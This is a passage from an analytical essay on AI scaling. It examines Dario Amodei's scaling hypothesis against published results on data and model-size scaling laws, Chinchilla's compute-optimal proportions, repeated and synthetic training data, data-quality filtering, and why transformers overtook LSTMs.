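| Translation, wrong tokens | −0.128 | 26% | 220 times |
| Text, next-character loss | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Text, next-word loss | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

The measures differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable, and some of the loss in text may be impossible to remove.

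Changing the model moved the curve up or down but left its slope almost unchanged. Two recurrent networks for text with different designs had nearly identical curves. Replacing the plain training procedure with Adam lowered the next-character loss by about 5% at every data size. Two different speech systems, one of them Deep Speech 2, improved at the same rate. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that affected the slope.

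This result seems to support Amodei strongly, since it suggests that a better method only lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. When the slope is shallow, though, even a small percentage can be equivalent to a lot of extra data. At the slope for next-character prediction, Adam's 5% reduction in loss is equivalent to about 1.7 times as much data, and a 20% reduction would be equivalent to about 11 times as much. In speech, a 20% reduction would be equivalent to only about twice as much. Methods could therefore matter most in language, where scaling later became famous. The group also tested only recurrent and convolutional networks, so its result doesn't show that a transformer would have the same slope.

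The study also suggests why the 2015 data curve bends. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. When the group enlarged the network along with the data, the error kept halving with each tenfold increase in data over most of the range. Amodei later told Fridman that scaling is like a chemical reaction, which stops if one ingredient runs out.

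Some of the largest runs fell short of the predicted line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones, which usually closed a significant part of the gap. This was sensible engineering, but it means that the straight lines partly reflect how much effort the researchers put into tuning.

### From speech to everything else

Amodei at first assumed that the pattern held only for speech or for a narrow class of models. That was a reasonable guess, because speech recognition has a correct answer for every example, Baidu had thousands of hours of labelled recordings, and many other problems had neither advantage. He changed his mind as he saw the same pattern in other work up to 2017, including OpenAI's Dota project.

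By the end of that year, the evidence supported the claim that, given plenty of data, a suitable objective and a trainable network, error on an individual task would probably keep falling along a smooth curve for at least another factor of ten in data. But the rate differed between tasks, and anyone who applied the slope for speech to language would have expected ten times the data to halve the loss, which would have been badly wrong. Language followed its own smooth curve over a far wider range. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used such a curve to predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs, but nobody could have known in 2017 that the curve would extend so far.

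The inference from speech recognition to intelligence in general was much weaker. Baidu could use nearly the same network for English and Mandarin, which is impressive, but it had to train a separate copy for each language. A speech recogniser that makes half as many errors still only recognises speech, and its error curve gives no reason to expect that it will begin to translate or reason. The speech results fit the essay's claim about "any given intelligent behavior" better than they fit the hope for one model that does everything.

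Amodei told those who saw robotics as a counterexample that the pattern held within the limited data available. This is a fair reply, and anyone can check it by training on a tenth of the available robot data, then half, then all of it, though he gave Patel no figures from such a test. Even if he was right, he conceded part of the objection, because a laboratory that cannot collect ten times as much robot data has to look for a method that learns as much from the data it already has.

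## Scaling model size, data and compute together in GPT-3 and Chinchilla

In 2024, Amodei compared scaling to a chemical reaction. He told Fridman that the three ingredients (bigger networks, longer training and more data) had to go up "linearly", in step with one another. The comparison doesn't specify how many training tokens a language model needs for each parameter. OpenAI published an answer in 2020, in a paper Amodei co-wrote, but it was far enough off that several laboratories wasted a large part of their compute over the next two years.

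### The 2020 scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two weren't in short supply. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents of these power laws.

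| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens of data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The group also changed the shape of the network while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. A network with only six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer design that OpenAI had used for GPT-2. This is good evidence that the network's shape matters little, although loss falls so slowly as compute grows that closing a 3% gap takes about 1.8 times as much compute.

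The paper's most influential advice was that a laboratory with ten times as much compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They had found that large models learn more from each token than small ones, so it took less compute to train a very large model and stop early, at a loss about 10% above where it would eventually settle, than to train a smaller one to the end.

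GPT-3 followed a few months later, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the scaling paper's advice with leading to models of this kind, which is plausible because Amodei and other members of the GPT-3 team had worked on that paper. They didn't follow the advice exactly, since for GPT-3's compute the fitted formula gives a model of about 310 billion parameters trained on even less data.

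Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that two of their own formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters. They estimated that this would happen at roughly three times the compute GPT-3 used, give or take a factor of ten.

### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using over 400 training runs on models of up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best proportion of model size to training data in three ways. First they trained models of many sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones saw too little text. Finally they fitted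 a formula to all the results.

All three methods indicated that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times as much compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier error partly to the learning rate, the size of each correction to the parameters. Engineers lower it on a schedule during training, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so short runs looked worse than they would have with schedules of their own length. This made small budgets seem to favour small models trained for longer, which exaggerated how fast model size should grow with the budget. The earlier runs were also mostly much smaller, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

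A difference in how parameters were counted may also have contributed. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, which make up a larger share of small models than of big ones. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), they account for 53% of the smallest model and 15% of the largest. Leaving them out shrinks the count proportionally more for small models, so model size appears to grow faster than it does.

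For the large-scale test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as its model Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also takes about a quarter as much compute to run.

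Part of this gain came from changes other than the proportion. Chinchilla also used an improved version of Adam and stored its parameters more precisely during training. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, these changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only these two comparable runs at full scale.

### The loss formula

Compute follows from the size of the model and the number of tokens:

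C = 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out the corrections takes about four more.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is again its lower limit, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss due to having too few parameters, and B/D^β the loss due to too little training data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which leads to these results:

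| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from too few parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from too little data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Almost five times as much of Gopher's loss came from lack of data as from lack of parameters. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size raised the loss by 0.031, and the extra text lowered it by 0.088.

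These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the Chinchilla team had then rounded β, which distorted the predictions. The new constants lower the formula's optimum from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which matches the other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also found that 20 was close to the best value for models trained on a different collection of text.

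The correction therefore supports the practical advice, but it halves the gap between the two models' predicted losses, which become 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher.

### The cost of the wrong proportion

The corrected formula also gives a rough estimate of how much compute was wasted. The last column below shows how much compute a well-proportioned model would need to reach the same loss, as a share of the compute the laboratory used. Megatron-Turing NLG was a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. The estimates extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the formula, which is least reliable for models with very little data per parameter.

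| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share of compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 61% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 34% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 100% |

Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute, so small errors in model size waste little. But following the 2020 advice took models further from the best proportion of model size to data with every increase in budget, so the waste grew as models got larger.

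Amodei's comparison to a chemical reaction fits fairly well here, except that progress slows rather than stops when data is limited. To match Chinchilla's loss with only 300 billion tokens, a model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. Adding more parameters after that would lower the loss by less and less, and never below 1.95.

Amodei's 2017 list names the right inputs but doesn't give their proportions, and he later co-authored a paper that got them wrong, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020). In 2024 he described scaling the inputs "linearly", which matches Hoffmann's result in the Chinchilla paper but contradicts the 2020 paper's advice.

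It still seems fair to count Chinchilla as a success for the hypothesis, since finding the proportion took no new architecture, only many training runs and a better learning-rate schedule. But the discovery was as valuable in practice as many inventions. It roughly halved the compute needed to reach Gopher's loss, and the reduction is larger at larger scales.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is only meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of people to use its model also has to pay for running it, so it may prefer a smaller model trained for far longer. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions current models with 2,000 tokens per parameter.

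### When training length is a separate item

As long as every token is new, the Chinchilla formula uses one number, D, for both the quantity of data and the length of training, which Amodei's 2026 list separates. A laboratory can change how many times it corrects the model by processing more or fewer tokens before each correction, but the total number of tokens and the compute stay the same.

The two items come apart when the model goes through the same text more than once:

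D = U × R

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes over them, or epochs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the usual scaling laws treat a repeated token the same as a new one. This simplification is reasonable when text is plentiful. Even Chinchilla went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, but Wikipedia made up only 1% of its training mix.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, used about 400 training runs to measure how well repeated text substitutes for new text. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens. The final loss was only 0.5% higher with four passes over 44 billion tokens than with all new text.

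To describe the results, the group replaced D in the loss formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R\*))

R\* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the experiments put it at about 15. For a collection of 100 billion tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
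| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6 trillion |

Longer training can substitute for more data, but only up to the equivalent of 16 times the original text. The true limit is probably lower, because the formula assumes that more passes never do harm. In some of the group's runs, including those with 44 passes, the loss began to rise midway through training because the model was memorising its text.

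In 2026, Chai and Xiong compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text to work out how much fresh text would have given the same loss. The second pass was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh text. After that, the value depended on the number of tokens processed per parameter. In runs of eight passes, the repeated tokens were worth nothing or did harm at 5 tokens per parameter, but were still worth about 65% as much as fresh ones at 300. The largest model in this experiment had only 361 million parameters, so the figures may not carry over to large models.

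The order of the text also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next, the loss was much higher than when they spread the repetitions out, even though the model saw the same tokens equally often. The two runs would not differ in any of the quantities on Amodei's list.

### More compute than text

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by only 3%. At Chinchilla's proportions, four times the compute requires twice the text. If both trends continue, labs will have to repeat text, produce new text, or find training methods that get more out of existing text.

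Researchers disagree about how to use extra compute when the amount of training text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing both model size and the number of passes over the text, with passes growing slightly faster. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for memorisation to the loss formula and, at high compute, recommends larger models with fewer passes. Chai and Xiong favour increasing both about equally, up to a point. With half a billion different tokens, they predict the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 passes. More compute than that would raise the loss, they predict, however it is divided between model size and passes.

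This limit on scaling depends on the training method. Chai and Xiong kept one method throughout, whereas Kim and colleagues tried to find the best method for a collection of only 200 million tokens. With standard settings, their model of 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one of 600 million. They then increased the weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and makes memorising harder. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, bigger models did better at every size they tried.

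They gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They estimated that all their improvements together could match the best result of the standard method with about a fifth of the data. They also trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and this model kept 83% of the gain from averaging.

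Weight decay and averaging are old ideas, and Kim and colleagues call their changes simple. This fits the weak reading of Amodei's hypothesis, because memorisation was a visible obstacle and the remedy is not specific to any subject. But it is a problem for the strong reading, because a laboratory that has used all the good text, like one short of robot data, cannot replace such a method with scale. However, the main experiments used about a seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's data, and the claim that the saving persists with more data is an extrapolation.

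Developers who run short of text can also generate more. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses one scaling law for repeated and paraphrased text, and distinguishes training runs limited by compute, data or model size. This resembles Amodei's picture of a reaction in which one ingredient runs out. In 2024 he told Fridman that data might run out but that he would bet against it, because models could generate more. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, had reached superhuman strength without any human games. However, the rules of Go determine who won, and there is no comparable test of quality for most generated text.

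### Whether pretraining still brings gains

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that Anthropic felt good about pretraining and that it was "continuing to give us gains". He is in a position to know, but he gave no figures, and his company's plans depend on whether pretraining still produces gains.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curves to models of up to 16 billion parameters and checked the result with one large run. OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's loss dates from 2023. The experiments on repeated text by Kim and colleagues and by Chai and Xiong used models of about two billion parameters or fewer. These published results make it likely that the curve continues when there is enough fresh text, but none of them comes from a leading model of 2026.

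Even if Amodei is right, "gains" could mean that models are improving as much as the corrected formula predicts or somewhat less. By that formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute would remove a third of the loss that can still be removed, but would lower the total loss by less than 3%. Better scores for a new Claude model wouldn't show whether pretraining is following the formula, because Anthropic also trains its models with reinforcement learning afterward. A laboratory could show this for its own models by publishing the loss at the end of pretraining for several compute budgets, next to the values it had predicted beforehand.

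## Data breadth and quality from GPT-1 to filtered web text

The Chinchilla formula counts every token the same, whether it comes from a romance novel, a chemistry lecture or a page of spam. Amodei's list separates the quality and breadth of data from its quantity.

Training only pushes a model to predict the text it receives. If that text is all novels, the loss on novels will fall smoothly as the collection grows, but the model will learn very little about what comes after a line of Python, even with ten times as many novels. Quality matters separately from breadth, because a million pages of spam can cover every subject and still teach a model very little.

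### From romance novels to Reddit links

Amodei's example is the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2. He told Patel in 2026 that GPT-1 had learned from about a billion words of text, "a bunch of fanfiction, I think actually", and that getting better at this text didn't help much with other kinds. Models began to generalise only when OpenAI trained them on a broad scrape of the internet.

His description of the data is nearly right. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the GPT-1 paper. A later audit, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), traced the collection to Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. About 26% of the books were romance, 14% were fantasy, and 5% were in a separate vampire category. Most of this was presumably original fiction rather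 than fanfiction, but the range was narrow. The GPT-1 paper calls the collection "diverse", which suggests that standards for breadth were lower at the time.

The claim that GPT-1 generalised poorly needs more qualification. After fine-tuning, a short second round of training on labelled examples of a task, GPT-1 beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks, including questions from school exams. Without first training on books, the same network averaged 59.9 instead of 74.7 on a set of language tasks, so GPT-1 had learned a good deal from the novels that was useful for other tasks.

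The group also tried some tasks without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Results on these tests improved steadily as GPT-1's training on novels continued. Amodei was talking about internal measurements of how well the model predicted other kinds of text, which the paper doesn't report, and he may well be right about those. But he also described GPT-1 to Patel in 2023 as "sort of halfway to everywhere".

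Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted to train GPT-2 on text about as many subjects as possible (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). They found serious quality problems in the obvious source, a public archive of web pages called Common Crawl, so they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. They took the score as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting. The collection, WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, or nearly 7 billion words at six bytes a word.

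GPT-2 could then attempt tasks without fine-tuning. It scored 55 out of 100 on a reading comprehension test where people score 89, matching or beating three of four older systems trained on more than 127,000 labelled questions. Its translations from English to French were slightly worse than translating word by word with a dictionary. In *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, Amodei recalls that he and his colleagues saw the beginning of something amazing, though some people saw only a bot that translated badly.

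Even bad translations were remarkable because the group had tried to remove every page that wasn't in English. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, or 0.025% of the text, and some of that French was in English pages that quoted a phrase and explained it. A broad collection of text contains demonstrations of tasks that nobody planned to teach. Amodei also told Patel that the model, given a list of house prices and floor areas, continued it by doing a rough linear regression, as the flat-price formula does.

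He noticed something similar with GPT-3, which could write simple Python programs. He told Midha that Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the scraped text and that OpenAI had made little effort to curate it. He concluded that a laboratory could make a model much better at programming by increasing that share. Changing the mix of data was therefore another way to improve a model, besides changing the total amount.

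### What else changed

GPT-2 had 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1 and perhaps seven times as much text. It could also take in twice as many tokens at once. Any of these might explain why it did better.

The paper allows a partial check because the group trained models of four sizes on WebText, and the smallest was the size of GPT-1. The table shows perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

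| Test | Best result before GPT-2 | Smallest WebText model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a long passage, perplexity | 99.8 | 35.1 | 8.6 |
| Missing nouns in children's books, accuracy | 85.7% | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), perplexity | 39.1 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| News text (Penn Treebank), perplexity | 46.5 | 65.9 | 35.8 |
| Shuffled news sentences, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.2 | 42.2 |

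The smallest model beat the previous best results on three of the paper's eight language-modelling data sets, and GPT-2 beat them on seven. Broad text was therefore enough for some transfer at GPT-1's size, but a larger model gained far more from it. The effect of size was even clearer on factual questions. GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly, while the smallest model did no better than the 1% achieved by always giving the most common answer to that type of question.

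The paper doesn't give GPT-1's scores on these tests or include a model of GPT-2's size trained on novels. To isolate the effect of breadth, someone would have to train one copy of a network on a billion words of fiction and another on a billion words of web pages, then test both on text from neither source. Amodei's explanation is plausible, and the French example supports it well, but we can't tell from this history how much of GPT-2's improvement came from breadth.

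### The same recipe with different text

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran controlled experiments on data quality. They gathered 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed the architecture and training settings for each model size, and changed only the text. Competing data sets got the same number of training tokens, so the compute was equal. The main measure, Core, averages scores on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

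These are the results for models of 7 billion parameters trained on about 138 billion tokens:

| Data set | How its makers chose the text | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages, simple rules | 34.2 |
| Dolma | Web pages plus sources such as Wikipedia | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | Web pages plus sources such as Wikipedia | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | Web pages, rules and removal of duplicates | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages that a classifier rated as educational | 38.7 |
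| DCLM-Baseline | Web pages that a different classifier preferred | 44.1 |

DCLM-Baseline is the group's own data set. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, already a good data set, scored only 41.9 despite using twice as many training tokens, and therefore twice the compute. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline still scored higher, so DCLM-Baseline's compute multiplier over FineWeb-Edu is more than 2.

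Li and colleagues' model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 48.9 on Core, close to the 49.2 of Meta's Llama 2, which used seven times as much compute. This comparison is less informative than the ones in the table because Meta used a different training recipe. A filter might also raise scores by letting in pages that contain the test questions. The group removed the overlaps it found with two major tests and retrained, and the scores didn't fall.

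*FLUX* (2026) describes a new pipeline for cleaning web text and measures the compute it saves in training models of 3 billion parameters. A model trained on the DCLM data needed 1.227 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach an aggregate score of 50.48%, while one trained on the FLUX data needed 8.044 × 10²⁰, or 34% less, a compute multiplier of about 1.5. If this gain combines with DCLM's gain over FineWeb-Edu, better selection of web pages has cut the compute needed by roughly a factor of three.

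DCLM-Baseline and FLUX each came out best in a test run by the team that made it, so outside confirmation is valuable. Nvidia trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens from each of three collections. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports their average scores on ten tasks as 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 for DCLM and 60.1 for Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC-HQ. Nvidia had an interest in its own collection's score but not in the order of the other two, which agrees with Li and colleagues' result.

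The seven-point spread is larger than the gain from the new kind of network layer that *Physics of Language Models* studies. Its experiments therefore had to use the same data for every architecture, or the choice of text could have hidden the layer's effect. The comparison is good evidence that data can matter more than a change to a network's design.

But a fixed recipe has its own bias. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), another set of controlled comparisons, chose its settings by experimenting with C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and warns that they may suit those two data sets better than some others. If the recipe were instead tuned separately for each data set, the winner might be whichever one received the most tuning. Li and colleagues found signs that gains from better data are largely independent of the training settings, so the bias is probably small compared with a multiplier of 2.

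### An ingredient or a clever method?

All this ingenuity falls under "quality of data" on Amodei's list. A defender of the strong reading can therefore count a better filter as more of a listed ingredient, so that the factor of three isn't a gain from methods. But this makes the hypothesis much less interesting. Data quality has no unit like the token, which measures quantity. If the only way to identify good data is to train a model on it and see whether the model is good, then "data quality matters" is close to being true by definition.

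Good data is hard to recognise by looking. Li and colleagues compared seven filters by training models of 1.4 billion parameters on web text. Without any of these filters, the model scored 27.5 on Core. Three filters lowered the score slightly, including one that kept the pages most likely to attract links. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised the score to 28.6. The best filter, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, raised it to 30.2.

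Its success depended on which examples of good text the group gave it. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were a collection of instructions and answers plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Few people would have guessed this, and the group found that human judgments of quality were of limited use. The improvement took cleverness, because somebody had to have an unusual idea and try it.

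The weak reading is easier to defend. Bad text obstructs learning, and removing it helps with many tasks at once. Even if nobody can define data quality, laboratories can measure it with small models before a large run, because the ranking of data sets changes little with scale. Across ten ways of selecting data, scores at 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion, and scores at 3 billion had a correlation of 0.98 with them.

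But the measurement depends on which tests are used. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares the compute multipliers of different data selection methods. A method that chose text to match the evaluation benchmarks had the highest average multiplier. The same effect may explain some of the success of Li and colleagues' best filter, since it favored text that resembles answers to questions.

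A filter like this can make the data narrower. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their training text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources. This raised the Core score of models trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9 but lowered the score of those trained on DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9. Their models were relatively weak at code and mathematics, which Core mostly doesn't test, and they added collections of both for their largest run. Amodei's 2026 version puts quality and breadth in a single item, but a laboratory may have to give up some of one to get the other.

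### The supply of text

Filtering also reduces the supply of text. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the 240 trillion that Li and colleagues started with. In 2024, Meta trained a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on 15 trillion tokens, nearly four times what the whole pool could supply under filtering that strict.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that training sets would match the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a date in that range. If training sets double every year from the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 in 2024, they will reach 240 trillion, the size of the web text collection DCLM-Pool, in 2028. The calculation is rough because DCLM-Pool contains many duplicates and leaves out everything after 2022.

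Amodei told Patel in 2023 that on a naive view "we're not that far from running out of data", but he guessed that a shortage wouldn't block progress. He said there were many other sources of data and many ways to generate it, though he wouldn't go into details. He added that it might be better if data did block progress.

Amodei told Fridman in 2024 that the internet has hundreds of trillions of words, but much of it is repetitive or drivel written for search engines. He mentioned having models generate text directly, and also models that reason step by step before answering, whose reasoning is in a way another kind of synthetic data. In the same answer he worried that text written by AI might lower the quality of the web. That worry is compatible with using synthetic data, because a laboratory can choose what to generate and throw away the failures, while a web scrape picks up whatever people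 have published.

### What synthetic text can replace

In the most successful approach so far, a model rewrites existing documents instead of inventing new ones. Nvidia used this approach for Nemotron-CC. *Physics of Language Models* describes an earlier experiment that suggests why it works. A model often couldn't answer questions about a piece of knowledge it had seen only in the same words, even 100 times, but it could when the training text expressed that knowledge in varied ways. Rewriting can therefore help without adding new facts. Nemotron-CC's three-point lead over DCLM doesn't measure this effect, though, because the two collections also contain different pages.

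A fair test of synthetic text has to compare it with repeating the original text, which requires no new text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) makes this comparison. In its smaller setting, the model trains on 200 billion tokens but has only 10 billion tokens of human text, so the baseline repeats that text 20 times. By Muennighoff's formula for repeated data, those 20 passes are equivalent to about 118 billion fresh tokens. Synthetic text would make up the missing 82 billion if it were as good as fresh human text, but would add nothing over the baseline if it were only as good as another pass.

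Training on synthetic text can also do harm. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a failure they called model collapse in Nature. They trained a model on text written by an earlier model, then repeated the process for several generations. The rarer patterns disappeared first, and eventually the models produced nonsense. In later experiments, keeping the original human text in the mix largely prevented this loss of breadth. If Amodei is right that larger models improve by learning more of the long tail of rare patterns, synthetic text that lacks those patterns leaves out what the models still have to learn.

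A laboratory with enough processors can partly make up for a shortage of data by generating text, as Amodei expected. It still has to decide what to generate and what to keep. For most text, deciding what to keep requires a filter, and the laboratory can't rely on its first guess about which filter will work.

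## From recurrent networks to the transformer

A defender of the strong reading can count a better text filter as one of Amodei's ingredients, but the transformer is harder to fit in because it was a new architecture. Patel based his objection on it, arguing that scaled-up LSTMs would not have led to Claude 2. Amodei replied that LSTMs block compute by cutting the network off from the distant past.

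Patel and Amodei could both be right, since a block can amount to needing far more compute. The answer depends on how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer, and on whether that ratio grows with scale.

### What the symmetry item covers

Amodei used two examples, convolutional networks and LSTMs, to explain symmetries, the architectural item on his list, to Patel. A convolutional network applies each of its small pattern detectors at every position in an image. A detector that covers 3 by 3 pixels has nine parameters. A network that had to learn the same pattern separately at each position in a 100 by 100 image would need more than 86,000 parameters.

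A recurrent network such as an LSTM has a similar symmetry in time. It applies the same formula at every token, so what it learns about a phrase at the start of a text also works in the middle.

The value of a built-in symmetry depends on how much data there is. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers on images without most of the structure that convolution provides. The transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. This fits Sutton's warning against building in symmetries, at least for laboratories with plenty of data. It also fits Amodei's milder statement that an architecture without symmetries may just be very inefficient.

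But symmetry doesn't explain why the transformer won. According to Amodei, the LSTM has the right symmetry for text. The transformer's central operation ignores word order, so designers have to supply word positions separately. The LSTM's weakness is its short reach, which is separate from symmetry. Amodei said transformers were "kind of within" his list, which is true only if the list includes a general rule against blocking information.

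### How an LSTM loses the start of a text

An LSTM's memory is a list of numbers of fixed length. At each new token, the network updates every number like this:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

The network recalculates f and i at each step, and both lie between 0 and 1. The value of f sets how much of the old memory is kept, and i sets how much new information is added.

Suppose the first sentence of a story gives the heroine's home town. Each later token multiplies the trace of that sentence by the factor f. If f is 0.99, then 37% of the trace remains after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. The network can keep f very close to 1 for some of its numbers, but anything it adds to them later mixes with their existing contents. It also has to select what to keep before it processes the text that will make the home town important.

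Training has the same problem in reverse. If the network fails to predict the town's name 1,000 tokens later, the correction has to travel back through all 1,000 updates. It shrinks along the way, so the network gets almost no signal to retain the name.

A transformer keeps a separate record of every token in the passage and uses an operation called attention to combine information from them. For each token, it calculates three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every earlier token to get a score for how well they match. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. If the home town gets a weight of 0.9, its value makes up 90% of the average, whether it appeared ten tokens ago or 1,000. During training, corrections travel back to the home town by the same direct route.

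The drawback is that comparing every pair of tokens takes much more computation as passages get longer. A passage of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs to compare, and one of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million. But a transformer can process a whole training passage at once, while an LSTM has to finish each token before it starts the next. Modern processors do thousands of calculations in parallel, so an LSTM leaves much of their capacity idle. Comparing the two by FLOP count leaves out this difference and so understates the transformer's practical advantage.

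Describing the transformer as the removal of an obstruction is more than hindsight, because researchers had identified the obstruction before the transformer existed. In 2014 Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues reported that recurrent translation systems got worse as sentences got longer. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio blamed the network's fixed-size summary of the sentence and added attention to a recurrent network. The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention and dropped recurrence.

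### Loss at each position

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar measurement for language models. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and recorded the loss at different positions. The LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the start of a passage, but did worse on later tokens.

The transformers' loss fell as a power law with position in the context, and it fell more steeply in larger models, so extra context helped larger transformers more. Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues had found in 2018 that LSTM language models used only about the last 200 tokens and were sensitive to word order only in the last 50 or so.

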